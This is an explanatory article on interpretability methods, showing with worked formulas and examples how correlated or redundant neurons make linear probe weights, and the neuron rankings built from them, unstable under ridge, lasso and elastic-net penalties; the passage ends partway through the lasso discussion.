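# Correlated and redundant neurons as a source of unstable probe weights

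## How does a probe turn into a ranking of neurons?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether the network represents some concept, such as "this word is a verb" or "this answer is false". Training gives the probe one weight for each neuron. Many researchers then rank the neurons by the size of their weights and treat the top-ranked ones as the neurons that matter for the concept. This is safe only if the weights reflect something stable about the network. When several neurons carry overlapping information, very different sets of weights can predict the concept equally well, so the ranking depends partly on choices that have little to do with the network.

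### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Here, a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which set the pattern for most of this work, uses this definition. So does *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which counts 9,984 neurons (13 layers of 768 coordinates each) in the base version of BERT, an early transformer language model.

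Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) offer two kinds of vector to probe, and studies differ in which they pick. The hidden state, also called the residual stream, is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Inside each layer there is also a feedforward network, which maps the hidden state to a new vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and projects the result back. Leaving out the attention part of the layer, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the step roughly as

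$$a^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\right), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,a^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{proj}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\gamma$ a normalization, $\phi$ the nonlinear function, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned parameters. The coordinates of $h$ are hidden-state dimensions. The coordinates of $a$ are feedforward units.

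The choice between feedforward units and hidden-state dimensions affects whether single neurons are worth ranking. Gurnee and colleagues expect single feedforward units to be meaningful on their own more often, because $\phi$ acts on each one separately. They see no such reason for hidden-state dimensions, where a concept can just as well lie along a direction that spans hundreds of coordinates. A ranking of hidden-state dimensions is therefore harder to justify, even if the probe's weights are stable.

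### The probe

Training a probe requires labeled examples. Each example consists of a text, the activations that the frozen model produces on it, and a label $y$ that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Dalvi and colleagues ran 20,000 sentences through a translation model and used standard taggers to label every word with its part of speech. The choice of negative examples affects what the probe learns. Gurnee and colleagues note that if the negatives for a politician probe are random tokens, the probe may only learn to detect people, because very few random tokens relate to people who aren't politicians.

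The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squashes the sum into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of the concept, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, suppose a probe uses two neurons with weights 2 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. On a token where their activations are 1.5 and 2, the log-odds are 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73.

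Training looks for the weights that make the true labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \left[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\right]$$

The token above adds 0.31 to this loss if the concept is present and 1.31 if it is absent. For a task with several labels, such as noun, verb and adjective, the probe has a separate weight vector for each label and turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

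This loss alone often isn't enough to fix the weights. With thousands of neurons and a limited number of examples, some weight vector may separate the two classes perfectly, and then doubling all the weights always lowers the loss further. So researchers add a penalty on large weights. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, set out the three common versions side by side, which in the notation above are

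$$\text{ridge:}\quad L(w) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

$$\text{lasso:}\quad L(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

$$\text{elastic net:}\quad L(w) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

The ridge penalty keeps every neuron in the probe while holding all the weights small. The lasso penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which makes it useful for finding a few specialized neurons. The elastic net combines the two penalties to produce a short list that can still include groups of neurons that work together. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. Some software uses its inverse, $C = 1/\lambda$, so a *larger* $C$ means a weaker penalty.

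### Why neurons need a common scale

A weight is the change in log-odds per unit of activation, so its size depends on how large the neuron's activations typically are. If one neuron's activations vary over a range a hundred times wider than another's, it needs a weight only a hundredth as large to have the same effect on the probe's output.

*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, shows the problem with a model that predicts the logarithm of a worker's wage. Judged by raw weights, union membership (−0.117) looks more than three times as important as work experience (0.035). But membership is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.5, while experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years. Multiplying each weight by its variable's standard deviation gives at most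 0.06 in size for union membership and about 0.43 for experience, so experience now ranks higher.

The standard remedy is standardization: subtract each neuron's mean $\mu_j$ from its activations and divide by its standard deviation $s_j$,

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

so that every neuron has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is more than a formality for language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) applies the same formula to transformer activations because a small subset of dimensions, with means far from zero and high variance, completely dominates a standard measure of similarity between vectors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a few outlier dimensions hold much of the variance, against maxima of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

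One could also train on unscaled activations and multiply the finished weights by the standard deviations, as in the wage example. Without a penalty, this gives the same answer as standardizing first, and the penalty in the wage example is close to zero. With a larger penalty the answers differ, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights during training. A neuron with activations a hundred times larger needs a weight a hundred times smaller for the same effect, so its ridge penalty is ten thousand times smaller. Training on unscaled activations therefore favors neurons with large activations, while sorting by raw weight afterwards pushes those same neurons down the list. Standardizing before training avoids both problems, and only then does it make sense to compare weights across neurons.

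### From weights to a ranking

For a single yes-or-no concept, the ranking orders neurons by absolute probe weight, $|w_j|, largest first. The ranking ignores the sign because a neuron that stops firing when the concept appears can be as informative as one that starts. Other methods score neurons differently, for example by comparing each neuron's average activation with and without the concept, but the discussion here concerns ranking by absolute probe weight.

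Ranking is harder with several labels, because each neuron has a weight for each label. Dalvi and colleagues handle this with what they call the weight mass, the sum of absolute weights for one label. Suppose four neurons have absolute weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the label "noun". The total is 10, so the top neuron alone covers 40% of the mass and the top two cover 70%. The algorithm starts with a very small percentage and collects, for every label, the top neurons that make up that share. It then raises the percentage step by step and adds new neurons to the end of the list, so neurons that enter earlier rank higher.

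Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, changed this step in an appendix. They had noticed that the algorithm draws equally on all labels, even when the labels need different numbers of neurons. In their example, label A has ten important neurons and label B has two. The first ten places then go to five neurons for A and five for B, which puts three unimportant neurons ahead of five important ones. (As Dalvi and colleagues describe the algorithm, it cuts each label's list at a share of the mass and not at a fixed count, so the split need not be exactly even, but the worry still seems fair.) Antverg and Belinkov instead take each neuron's mean absolute weight over all labels,

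$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{j,k}|$$

where $K$ is the number of labels, and sort by that. They report that it worked better in early experiments. It has a bias of its own, though. With three labels, a neuron with weights 3, 0 and 0 scores 1.0 and ranks below a neuron with weights of 1.2 on all three, even if it is by far the best detector of its one label. So even with the probe held fixed, "the" ranking for a task with several labels depends on a rule that somebody had to choose.

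The regularization strength is another such choice. Dalvi and colleagues used an elastic net and note that its two multipliers directly control the final ranking. They tried a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging. With no penalty the probe was right on 94.01% of words, and at the setting they chose ($10^{-5}$ for both multipliers) on 93.40%. Every weaker setting in the grid fell between those two figures, so accuracy gave them little reason to prefer one over another. Durrani and colleagues found choosing by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaced it with an automatic search for the setting that maximizes

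$$S = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only its top 20% of neurons, $A_b$ its accuracy with only the bottom 20%, $A_z$ the accuracy of a probe trained without a penalty, and $A_l$ the accuracy with the penalty under test. The score is higher when the gap between $A_t$ and $A_b$ is wide and the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. It does not measure whether a second run would rank the same neurons at the top.

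### What people want from a ranking

The most basic use of a neuron ranking is to learn whether the network stores a concept in a handful of neurons or spreads it over hundreds. Rankings are also used for pruning and compression. Durrani and colleagues retrained a part-of-speech probe on BERT's 400 top-ranked neurons, 4% of the total, and got 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all the neurons. If a few neurons are enough, later systems can read only those.

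Editing is the most ambitious use, and the one where a wrong ranking would do most harm. Dalvi and colleagues mention early experiments in which they changed neurons tied to verb tense and so controlled whether a translation came out in the present or the past, and they suggest looking for neurons behind sensitive attributes such as gender. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use a lasso probe to pick out feedforward units that predict false answers, then scale those units up and down to change the model's behavior. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses probe weights to choose which units to correct in order to make a model less sycophantic. (Its units come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations in other units, so they are not neurons in the sense used here.)

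These rankings rest on the assumption that a larger weight means a more important neuron. *A Few Bad Neurons* states, "The larger the absolute value, the stronger the signal." Gao and colleagues write that the weights of their linear probe are "directly interpretable as the marginal contribution of each neuron to the hallucination log-odds".

There is evidence for the assumption. When Dalvi and colleagues took their trained English part-of-speech probe and silenced all but the top 10% of neurons, it still labeled 69.8% of words correctly. With only the bottom 10%, it labeled 15.8% correctly, so the ranking is clearly not noise. But the gap is much smaller if one trains a fresh probe on each subset, with 89.1% accuracy for the top 10% and 80.6% for the bottom 10%. Most of the information that the first probe took from its high-weight neurons was also available, in some combination, from the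 low-weight ones. A low weight in the first probe meant that the neuron added little given the others, but the neuron could still carry information about part of speech.

The claim about marginal contributions depends on the same condition. If one input rises by one unit and every other input stays fixed, the probe's log-odds change by exactly that input's weight. Holding the other inputs fixed can make the weight misleading when inputs are correlated. In the wage data, age gets a negative weight (−0.031), although wage rises with age when the two are plotted alone. The weight describes a comparison between an older worker and a younger one with the same experience and education, which is an odd comparison because age and experience rise together.

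When two neurons have identical activations on every input, the data can't determine how a probe should divide weight between them. Call their shared activation $x$ and suppose the best log-odds for the concept are $2x$. Weights of 2 and 0 produce that, as do 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. These four probes give the same probability on every input, so they have the same accuracy and, before any penalty, the same loss. But sorting by absolute weight puts the first neuron on top with 2 and 0, puts the second on top with 0 and 2, and ties them with 1 and 1. With 5 and −3, the first neuron is on top again, and the second looks like strong evidence *against* the concept. Collecting more labeled examples won't help, because the two neurons have identical activations on those too.

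## Why does correlation between neurons leave their weights undetermined?

With two identical neurons, training can determine only the sum of their weights, because the difference between their activations is zero on every example. More generally, the weights are undetermined whenever there are coefficients $v_1, \dots, v_d$, not all zero, such that $v_1x_1 + \dots + v_dx_d$ has the same value $c$ on every example. Adding $t$ times these coefficients to the weights shifts every log-odds by $tc$, and subtracting $tc$ from the constant $b$ cancels the shift, so the predictions and the loss are the same for every $t$. For example, if a third neuron always equals the sum of the first two, the weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 3, −2) all describe the same probe. Ranking the neurons by weight puts the third neuron last with the first set of weights and first with the second. In such cases, the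 neurons' correlation matrix has no inverse. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, note that the least-squares weights are then not unique.

### Two neurons that almost agree

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so the more common problem is a pair that agrees almost all the time. Linear regression, where the probe predicts a number and not a probability, gives exact formulas for this case. Take two standardized neurons with correlation $\rho$ and suppose the target is

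$$y = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a researcher fits the weights by least squares on $n$ examples, their covariance matrix over repeated draws of the noise is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,C^{-1}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

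The diagonal entries give the variance of each weight. The off-diagonal entries are negative, so when one weight comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives the variance of the sum, and subtracting twice the covariance gives the variance of the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 + \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 - \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

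As $\rho$ approaches 1, the variances of the two weights and of their difference grow without limit, while the variance of their sum shrinks to $\sigma^2/n$.

Let $\rho = 0.99$, $n = 1000$ and $\sigma = 1$. The standard deviation is then about 0.22 for each estimated weight, 0.03 for their sum and 0.45 for their difference. If the true weights are 0.3 and 0.2, estimates of 0.52 and −0.02 are about as likely as estimates of 0.08 and 0.42, and both pairs have the correct sum of 0.5. The estimated difference is roughly normal around 0.1, so in about 41% of samples it is negative and the neuron with the smaller true weight ranks first. Ranking by absolute weight gives the same figure, because the estimated sum is practically never negative. In about 28% of samples, one of the two neurons gets a negative weight, although both true weights are positive.

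Unlike with exact copies, more data helps here, but slowly. It would take about 54,000 examples to reduce the share of samples with the wrong order to 5%, compared with about 540 if the neurons were uncorrelated.

Only examples where the two neurons disagree can show which one the target follows, and highly correlated neurons rarely disagree by much. The variance of $z_1 - z_2$ is $2(1-\rho) = 0.02$, compared with 3.98 for $z_1 + z_2$. Sharma and colleagues make the same point using the eigenvectors of $C$, which are the sum, with eigenvalue $1+\rho$, and the difference, with eigenvalue $1-\rho$. Least squares divides by these eigenvalues, so a small eigenvalue magnifies noise. In the example, the covariance with the target is 0.498 for the first neuron and 0.497 for the second. Least squares divides this gap of 0.001 by 0.01 to recover the true difference of 0.1 between the weights. But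 sampling noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.0045, more than four times the gap, and the division magnifies this noise too.

Larger groups behave in the same way. *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (Tsao, 2018) shows that an average of the weights of strongly correlated, standardized variables can be estimated very accurately even when none of the individual weights can. *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (2017) points out that the weights of variables outside the group may still be accurate. So a probe may have reliable weights for some neurons and nearly arbitrary weights for those in a correlated group.

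### The variance inflation factor

With more than two neurons, what matters is how well all the others together predict a given neuron. Let $R_j^2$ be the share of neuron $j$'s variance that a linear regression on all the other neurons explains. For standardized neurons, the variance of its weight is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

The second factor is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* defines it as the factor by which correlation among the predictors inflates the variance of a coefficient. Correlation has this effect because least squares estimates a neuron's weight only from the part of its activation that the other neurons can't predict. If they predict 98% of its variance, only the remaining 2% can be used to estimate the weight.

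For a pair of neurons, $R_j^2$ is $\rho^2$. The table continues the example with $n = 1000$, $\sigma = 1$ and true weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

| Correlation ρ | VIF | SD of one weight | SD of the sum | SD of the difference | Samples with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 41% |

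With a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 50, 1,000 examples leave a weight as uncertain as 20 examples would if the neurons were uncorrelated. The VIF rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1, but a correlation of 0.5 adds little uncertainty.

Sharma and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that a VIF above 10 signals severe collinearity. But UC San Diego's *More on Multicollinearity (MC)* says there is no theoretical way to set the threshold. This is because the VIF is only one factor in the variance formula, and a large enough $n$ can offset it. The gap between the true weights also matters. If the true weights in the example were 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated weights would hardly ever come out in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.95.

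A variable with a high VIF can still have one of the largest weights in a model. Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear model that uses 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which the material becomes superconducting. One feature, an average of atomic radii, had a VIF of around 10,000, which means that the other 80 features predict it almost perfectly. Its weight was still among the largest.

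### From linear to logistic regression

Most probes are logistic, and logistic regression has no exact formula like the one above. In large samples, though, the inverse of the curvature matrix gives the covariance of the weights. The curvature matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss, so it measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez (2026), in *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models*, write it as $X^\top W X$. Here $X$ contains the activations, with one row per example, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of example weights, which for logistic regression are $p_i(1-p_i)$. If one moves the probe's weights along a direction $v$, the curvature is

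$$v^\top X^\top W X\, v = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)^2$$

Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ never exceeds ¼, the curvature of the logistic loss along $v$ is at most a quarter of $\sum_i (v \cdot x_i)^2$. If the activations barely vary along $v$, the loss is nearly flat along $v$, whatever the labels are. The collinearity problem therefore always carries over from linear to logistic regression. The variances of the estimated weights are also at least four times those of a linear regression with $\sigma = 1$ on the same activations. If 0.3 and 0.2 are log-odds weights for the two neurons with $\rho = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the estimated difference rises to about 0.9, and the estimated weights are in the wrong order in about 46% of samples.

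Logistic regression adds another difficulty, because examples the probe classifies confidently contribute little to the sum. An example classified with probability 0.99 contributes $0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$, about 4% of the maximum of 0.25. When a concept is easy to predict, the probe classifies most examples this confidently, and the few uncertain ones determine the weights.

Simulation results match the formula. In *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021), which covers medical prediction models, the error in the coefficients of plain logistic regression grew as collinearity increased. The alternatives, which included ridge and elastic net, had smaller errors, and collinearity had no consistent effect on those errors.

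### Collinearity that pairwise correlations miss

A natural check for redundancy is to compute the correlation between every pair of neurons and look for high values. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* gives 0.7 as the correlation above which two variables shouldn't go into the same model. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) use the same cutoff for feedforward units in language models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. A high correlation reveals redundancy, but neurons can also be redundant when every pairwise correlation is low.

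Take 20 independent neurons with variance 1, and a 21st that always equals their average. The average has variance 1/20, and its covariance with each of the 20 is also 1/20, so the correlation is

$$\frac{1/20}{\sqrt{1/20}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.22$$

All other pairs have a correlation of zero. No pair has a correlation near 0.7, yet the 20 neurons exactly determine the activation of the 21st, and its VIF is infinite.

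In this example, even the broad conclusion drawn from the ranking is undetermined. After standardization, a weight of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ on the averaging neuron and zero on the rest gives exactly the same predictions as zero on the averaging neuron and 1 on each of the other 20. A reader would conclude from the first set of weights that the network stores the concept in a single neuron, but from the second that it spreads the concept evenly over 20.

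The VIF detects this case because it uses all the other neurons at once, but a fixed cutoff can still miss part of the group. If the averaging neuron has noise of its own that makes up 1% of its variance, its VIF is 100. The other 20 neurons each have a VIF of only about 6, which is below the usual cutoff, even though their weights still trade off against the averaging neuron's weight.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem

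Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on examples that it did not see in training. This guards against overfitting but says almost nothing about whether the weights are well determined. In the two-neuron regression, an error in the weights adds the following to the mean squared error on new examples from the same distribution:

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,(\text{error in the sum})^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,(\text{error in the difference})^2$$

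When $\rho$ is 0.99, the second term multiplies a large error by a tiny factor. Substituting the variances derived earlier cancels $\rho$ and leaves each term equal to exactly $\sigma^2/n$ on average. Estimating the two weights therefore adds $2\sigma^2/n$ to the expected held-out error, or 0.002 in the example, whether the neurons are independent or nearly identical. The noise alone contributes 1, so no one could tell from the held-out error that the weights are poorly determined. Approximately the same cancellation occurs in logistic regression in large samples.

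Very different weights can give almost the same error. Swapping the true weights of 0.3 and 0.2 reverses the neurons' ranking but adds only 0.0002 to the mean squared error. Replacing them with 1.0 and −0.5, so that the second neuron seems to count strongly against the target, adds about 0.01. Sharma and colleagues call directions in which the weights can change this much with little effect on the error "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that can move a long way with little change in energy.

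Their superconductivity model predicted well with 810 training examples, but over 500 resampled training sets the standard deviation of many weights was at least as large as their mean. With 16,200 examples, the weights became stable and the model explained 73.5% of the variance on test data, against 73.8% in training, so it was hardly overfitting. Even then, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights of opposite sign, although the two are strongly correlated and both are related to the target in the same direction. More data can make the weights reproducible, but they still describe small differences between nearly identical features.

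Probes on language models can also perform steadily while their weights vary. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained ridge probes on standardized hidden-state dimensions of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning into a run without reasoning leads to the right answer. They split each task's questions into five parts and trained five versions of every probe, each leaving out a different part. The median standard deviation across the five parts was only 0.011 in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But for the two least similar versions of a probe, the median cosine similarity of the weight vectors was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction.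 That is a sizable difference, since any two versions share three quarters of their training questions. The difference between the class means was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.99. Collinearity probably isn't the only cause, since any weight vector with thousands of entries picks up some sampling noise, but the pattern is what the formulas predict.

Methods that all separate two classes cleanly can still produce very different weights. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three ways of finding a separating direction in a model's activations: logistic regression, the class-mean difference, and a version of that difference corrected for the covariance of the activations. All three separate the classes cleanly. But the average absolute cosine between logistic regression and the corrected difference is 0.30, and between logistic regression and the plain difference it is 0.07,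 close to what two unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some disagreement is expected because the methods optimize different things.

Good held-out accuracy can hide poorly determined weights only while the neurons stay correlated. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) notes that accurate predictions are possible in the region where the collinearity approximately holds. Outside that region, different weights can give very different predictions. On an input where $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -2$, the weights 0.3 and 0.2 predict 0.2, while 1.0 and −0.5 predict 3.0. Ordinary test data contains almost no such inputs when $\rho = 0.99$, but an experimenter creates them by editing one neuron and leaving the other unchanged.

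### More neurons than examples

If a probe has more neurons than training examples, some directions in weight space are undetermined even if no two neurons are related. The probe produces one log-odds value per example, so with $d$ weights and $n$ examples, there are at least $d - n$ independent ways to change the weights without changing any of the log-odds.

Probes that cover all the feedforward units of a model at once commonly have more weights than training examples. Cavus and colleagues trained lasso probes on 348,160 units of Gemma 3 4B, with 2,000 questions per dataset and ten sampled answers per question. Even if every answer counted as a separate example, there would be only 20,000 examples per dataset, which would leave more than 328,000 directions in weight space undetermined before the lasso penalty is applied. One of these probes still reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical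 questions with just eight units.

Unlike the directions discussed so far, these are flat only on the training examples. Activations on new text can vary along them, so two probes that agree perfectly in training may disagree on held-out data. Held-out accuracy can then rule out some candidates, but it can't distinguish between those that differ only in how they divide weight within a correlated group.

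Logistic regression can fail even with more examples than neurons, because its loss has no minimum once some weight vector separates the two classes perfectly. Thomas Cover showed that if the labels are random and balanced, perfect separation becomes almost certain in large problems once the ratio of neurons to examples, $d/n$, exceeds ½. For one 768-neuron layer of BERT, that means any dataset with fewer than about 1,500 examples, even though there is nothing to learn. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) prove that, for normally distributed inputs, the threshold is lower when the labels do depend on the inputs, and falls further as the relationship gets stronger. Unbalanced classes also lower it, to about 0.26 when 90% of the random labels are the same.

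Their threshold doesn't depend on how correlated the inputs are, as long as no input is an exact combination of the others. In *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026), a logistic model for diagnosing glaucoma has no finite solution. The paper cites both the ratio $d/n = 0.32$ and correlations as high as 0.996 between measurements of the same optic disc. If the result for normally distributed inputs is a fair guide, the ratio and a strong signal are enough to explain the missing solution, and the correlations also make the individual weights hard to determine. In either case, the unpenalized loss has no best weight vector, so any reported weights depend on the penalty or on where the solver stopped.

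## How do the usual penalties divide weight among redundant neurons?

When neurons duplicate each other, the data fix only their combined weight, and the penalty determines how a probe divides it. An example with eleven neurons shows how much the ranking then depends on the penalty. Ten of the neurons are identical and carry a signal $s$. The eleventh, the separate neuron, carries a different signal $t$. Both signals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they are uncorrelated, and the target is

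$$y = 1.0\,s + 0.3\,t$$

Any one of the copies explains 92% of the target's variance, and the separate neuron explains the other 8%. A reader who wants to know which neurons carry the concept would expect the copies to rank first.

The probe here is a linear regression, because its weights have exact formulas. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] + \lambda_1\sum_j |w_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

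where $\hat y$ is the probe's prediction. With $\lambda_2 = 0$ this is the lasso, with $\lambda_1 = 0$ it is ridge, and with both it is the elastic net. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, use the same scaling for the software package glmnet, except that they write $\lambda_1 = \lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda(1-\alpha)$, so that $\alpha$ sets the mix and $\lambda$ the overall strength.

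### Ridge dilutes a signal that many neurons carry

Suppose the ten copies have a total weight of $W$. If one copy has all of it, the sum of squared weights is $W^2$. If all ten share it equally, the sum is only $W^2/10$, and no other split makes it smaller. A ridge probe therefore gives every copy the same weight $w$. Writing $v$ for the separate neuron's weight, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12(1-10w)^2 + \tfrac12(0.3-v)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(10w^2+v^2\right)$$

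Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $(10+\lambda)\,w = 1$ and $(1+\lambda)\,v = 0.3$, so

$$w = \frac{1}{10+\lambda}, \qquad v = \frac{0.3}{1+\lambda}$$

| Ridge strength λ | Each copy | All ten copies together | Separate neuron | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.300 | separate neuron |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.150 | separate neuron |
| 2.86 | 0.078 | 0.78 | 0.078 | tie |
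| 10 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.027 | copies |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.003 | copies |

With a weak penalty, the separate neuron ranks first and the ten neurons with the stronger signal share the last ten places. Keeping only the top neuron would lose 92% of what the probe could predict. The order reverses at $\lambda = 2/0.7 \approx 2.86$, although the network and the data do not change.

With a very weak penalty, each of $k$ copies gets a weight of about $1/k$, so four copies are enough to push every weight below 0.3.

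The probe relies more on the copied signal than on the separate neuron. At $\lambda = 1$, the copies together keep 91% of their unpenalized weight, while the separate neuron keeps half of its own. In general, $k$ identical neurons act like a single neuron with a penalty of $\lambda/k$, and the probe splits that neuron's weight equally among them. This also holds for logistic probes, because the predictions depend only on the neurons' total weight. So when a network stores a signal in more neurons, a ridge probe relies more on the signal but gives each neuron less weight, which makes each one look less important.

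Friedman and colleagues write that ridge gives $k$ identical predictors each a coefficient $1/k$ the size that one would get if fitted alone. This is exact only as the penalty goes to zero. At $\lambda = 1$, a single copy fitted alone would get 0.5, and a tenth of that is 0.05, but each of ten copies actually gets 0.091. Friedman and colleagues present the $1/k$ rule as a benefit because correlated predictors "borrow strength" from each other, and for prediction it usually is one. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* lists the same rule among the drawbacks of ridge, and for ranking it clearly is a drawback.

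A common reason for using ridge in neuron studies is that it gives highly correlated neurons similar weights. Fan and colleagues recommend it for such neurons because this grouping helps to discover neurons that learn a concept jointly. But ridge also dilutes the weight across the group, so if a researcher keeps only the few neurons with the largest absolute weights, neurons from larger groups are less likely to be included.

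### Very strong ridge ignores the correlations

The copies win under strong ridge for a reason that applies to any set of neurons. If $C$ is the correlation matrix of the standardized neurons and $c$ lists each neuron's covariance with the target, the ridge weights are

$$w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1}c$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $C$, the correlations in $C$ hardly matter and the weights are close to $c/\lambda$. The ranking is then the one a researcher would get by looking at each neuron on its own. In the example, each copy has a covariance of 1.0 with the target and the separate neuron has 0.3. The ratio of their weights moves toward 3.3 as the penalty grows, and it is already 3.1 at $\lambda = 100$.

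If the label is binary, a standardized neuron's covariance with it is the difference between the neuron's two class means times $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. Since $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the same for every neuron, a very strong ridge penalty ranks neurons by their standardized class-mean difference. The same is true for logistic probes with a very strong ridge penalty.

Zou and Hastie (2005), who introduced the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, derive a similar limit for it, in which predictors are treated one at a time. They acknowledge that ignoring the dependence between predictors may look illegitimate, but note that such methods have worked well in practice. On a prostate cancer dataset with eight clinical measurements, cross-validation chose a ridge strength of 1,000, the largest they report for any example, and the elastic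 net became identical to the one-at-a-time method. Its mean squared error on the test set was 0.381, compared with 0.499 for the lasso and 0.586 for least squares. With only 30 test patients and standard errors of 0.11 to 0.18, this is weak evidence that it was the better method, but it shows that tuning for accuracy can lead all the way to the limit.

A ranking in this limit has the opposite flaw. The top ten neurons in the example are all copies of one signal, so a researcher who keeps them keeps only that signal.

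The size of the dataset can also affect where a probe falls between the two extremes. Many programs sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so a given penalty multiplier has less effect as the number of examples grows. With a summed loss, a multiplier of 5,000 is equivalent to $\lambda = 5$ for 1,000 examples, which puts the copies first, and to $\lambda = 0.5$ for 10,000 examples, which puts the separate neuron first.

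### The lasso leaves the split open

The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights. As long as the copies' weights all have the same sign, that sum is just their total $W$, however they share it. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ the part of the objective that involves the copies is

$$\tfrac12(1-W)^2 + 0.1\,W$$

which is smallest at $W = 0.9$. The separate neuron gets $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. Every way of dividing 0.9 among the ten copies without negative weights is an exact minimum. Splits with mixed signs are worse. Weights of 1.0 and −0.1 also add up to 0.9, for example, but their absolute values add up to 1.1.

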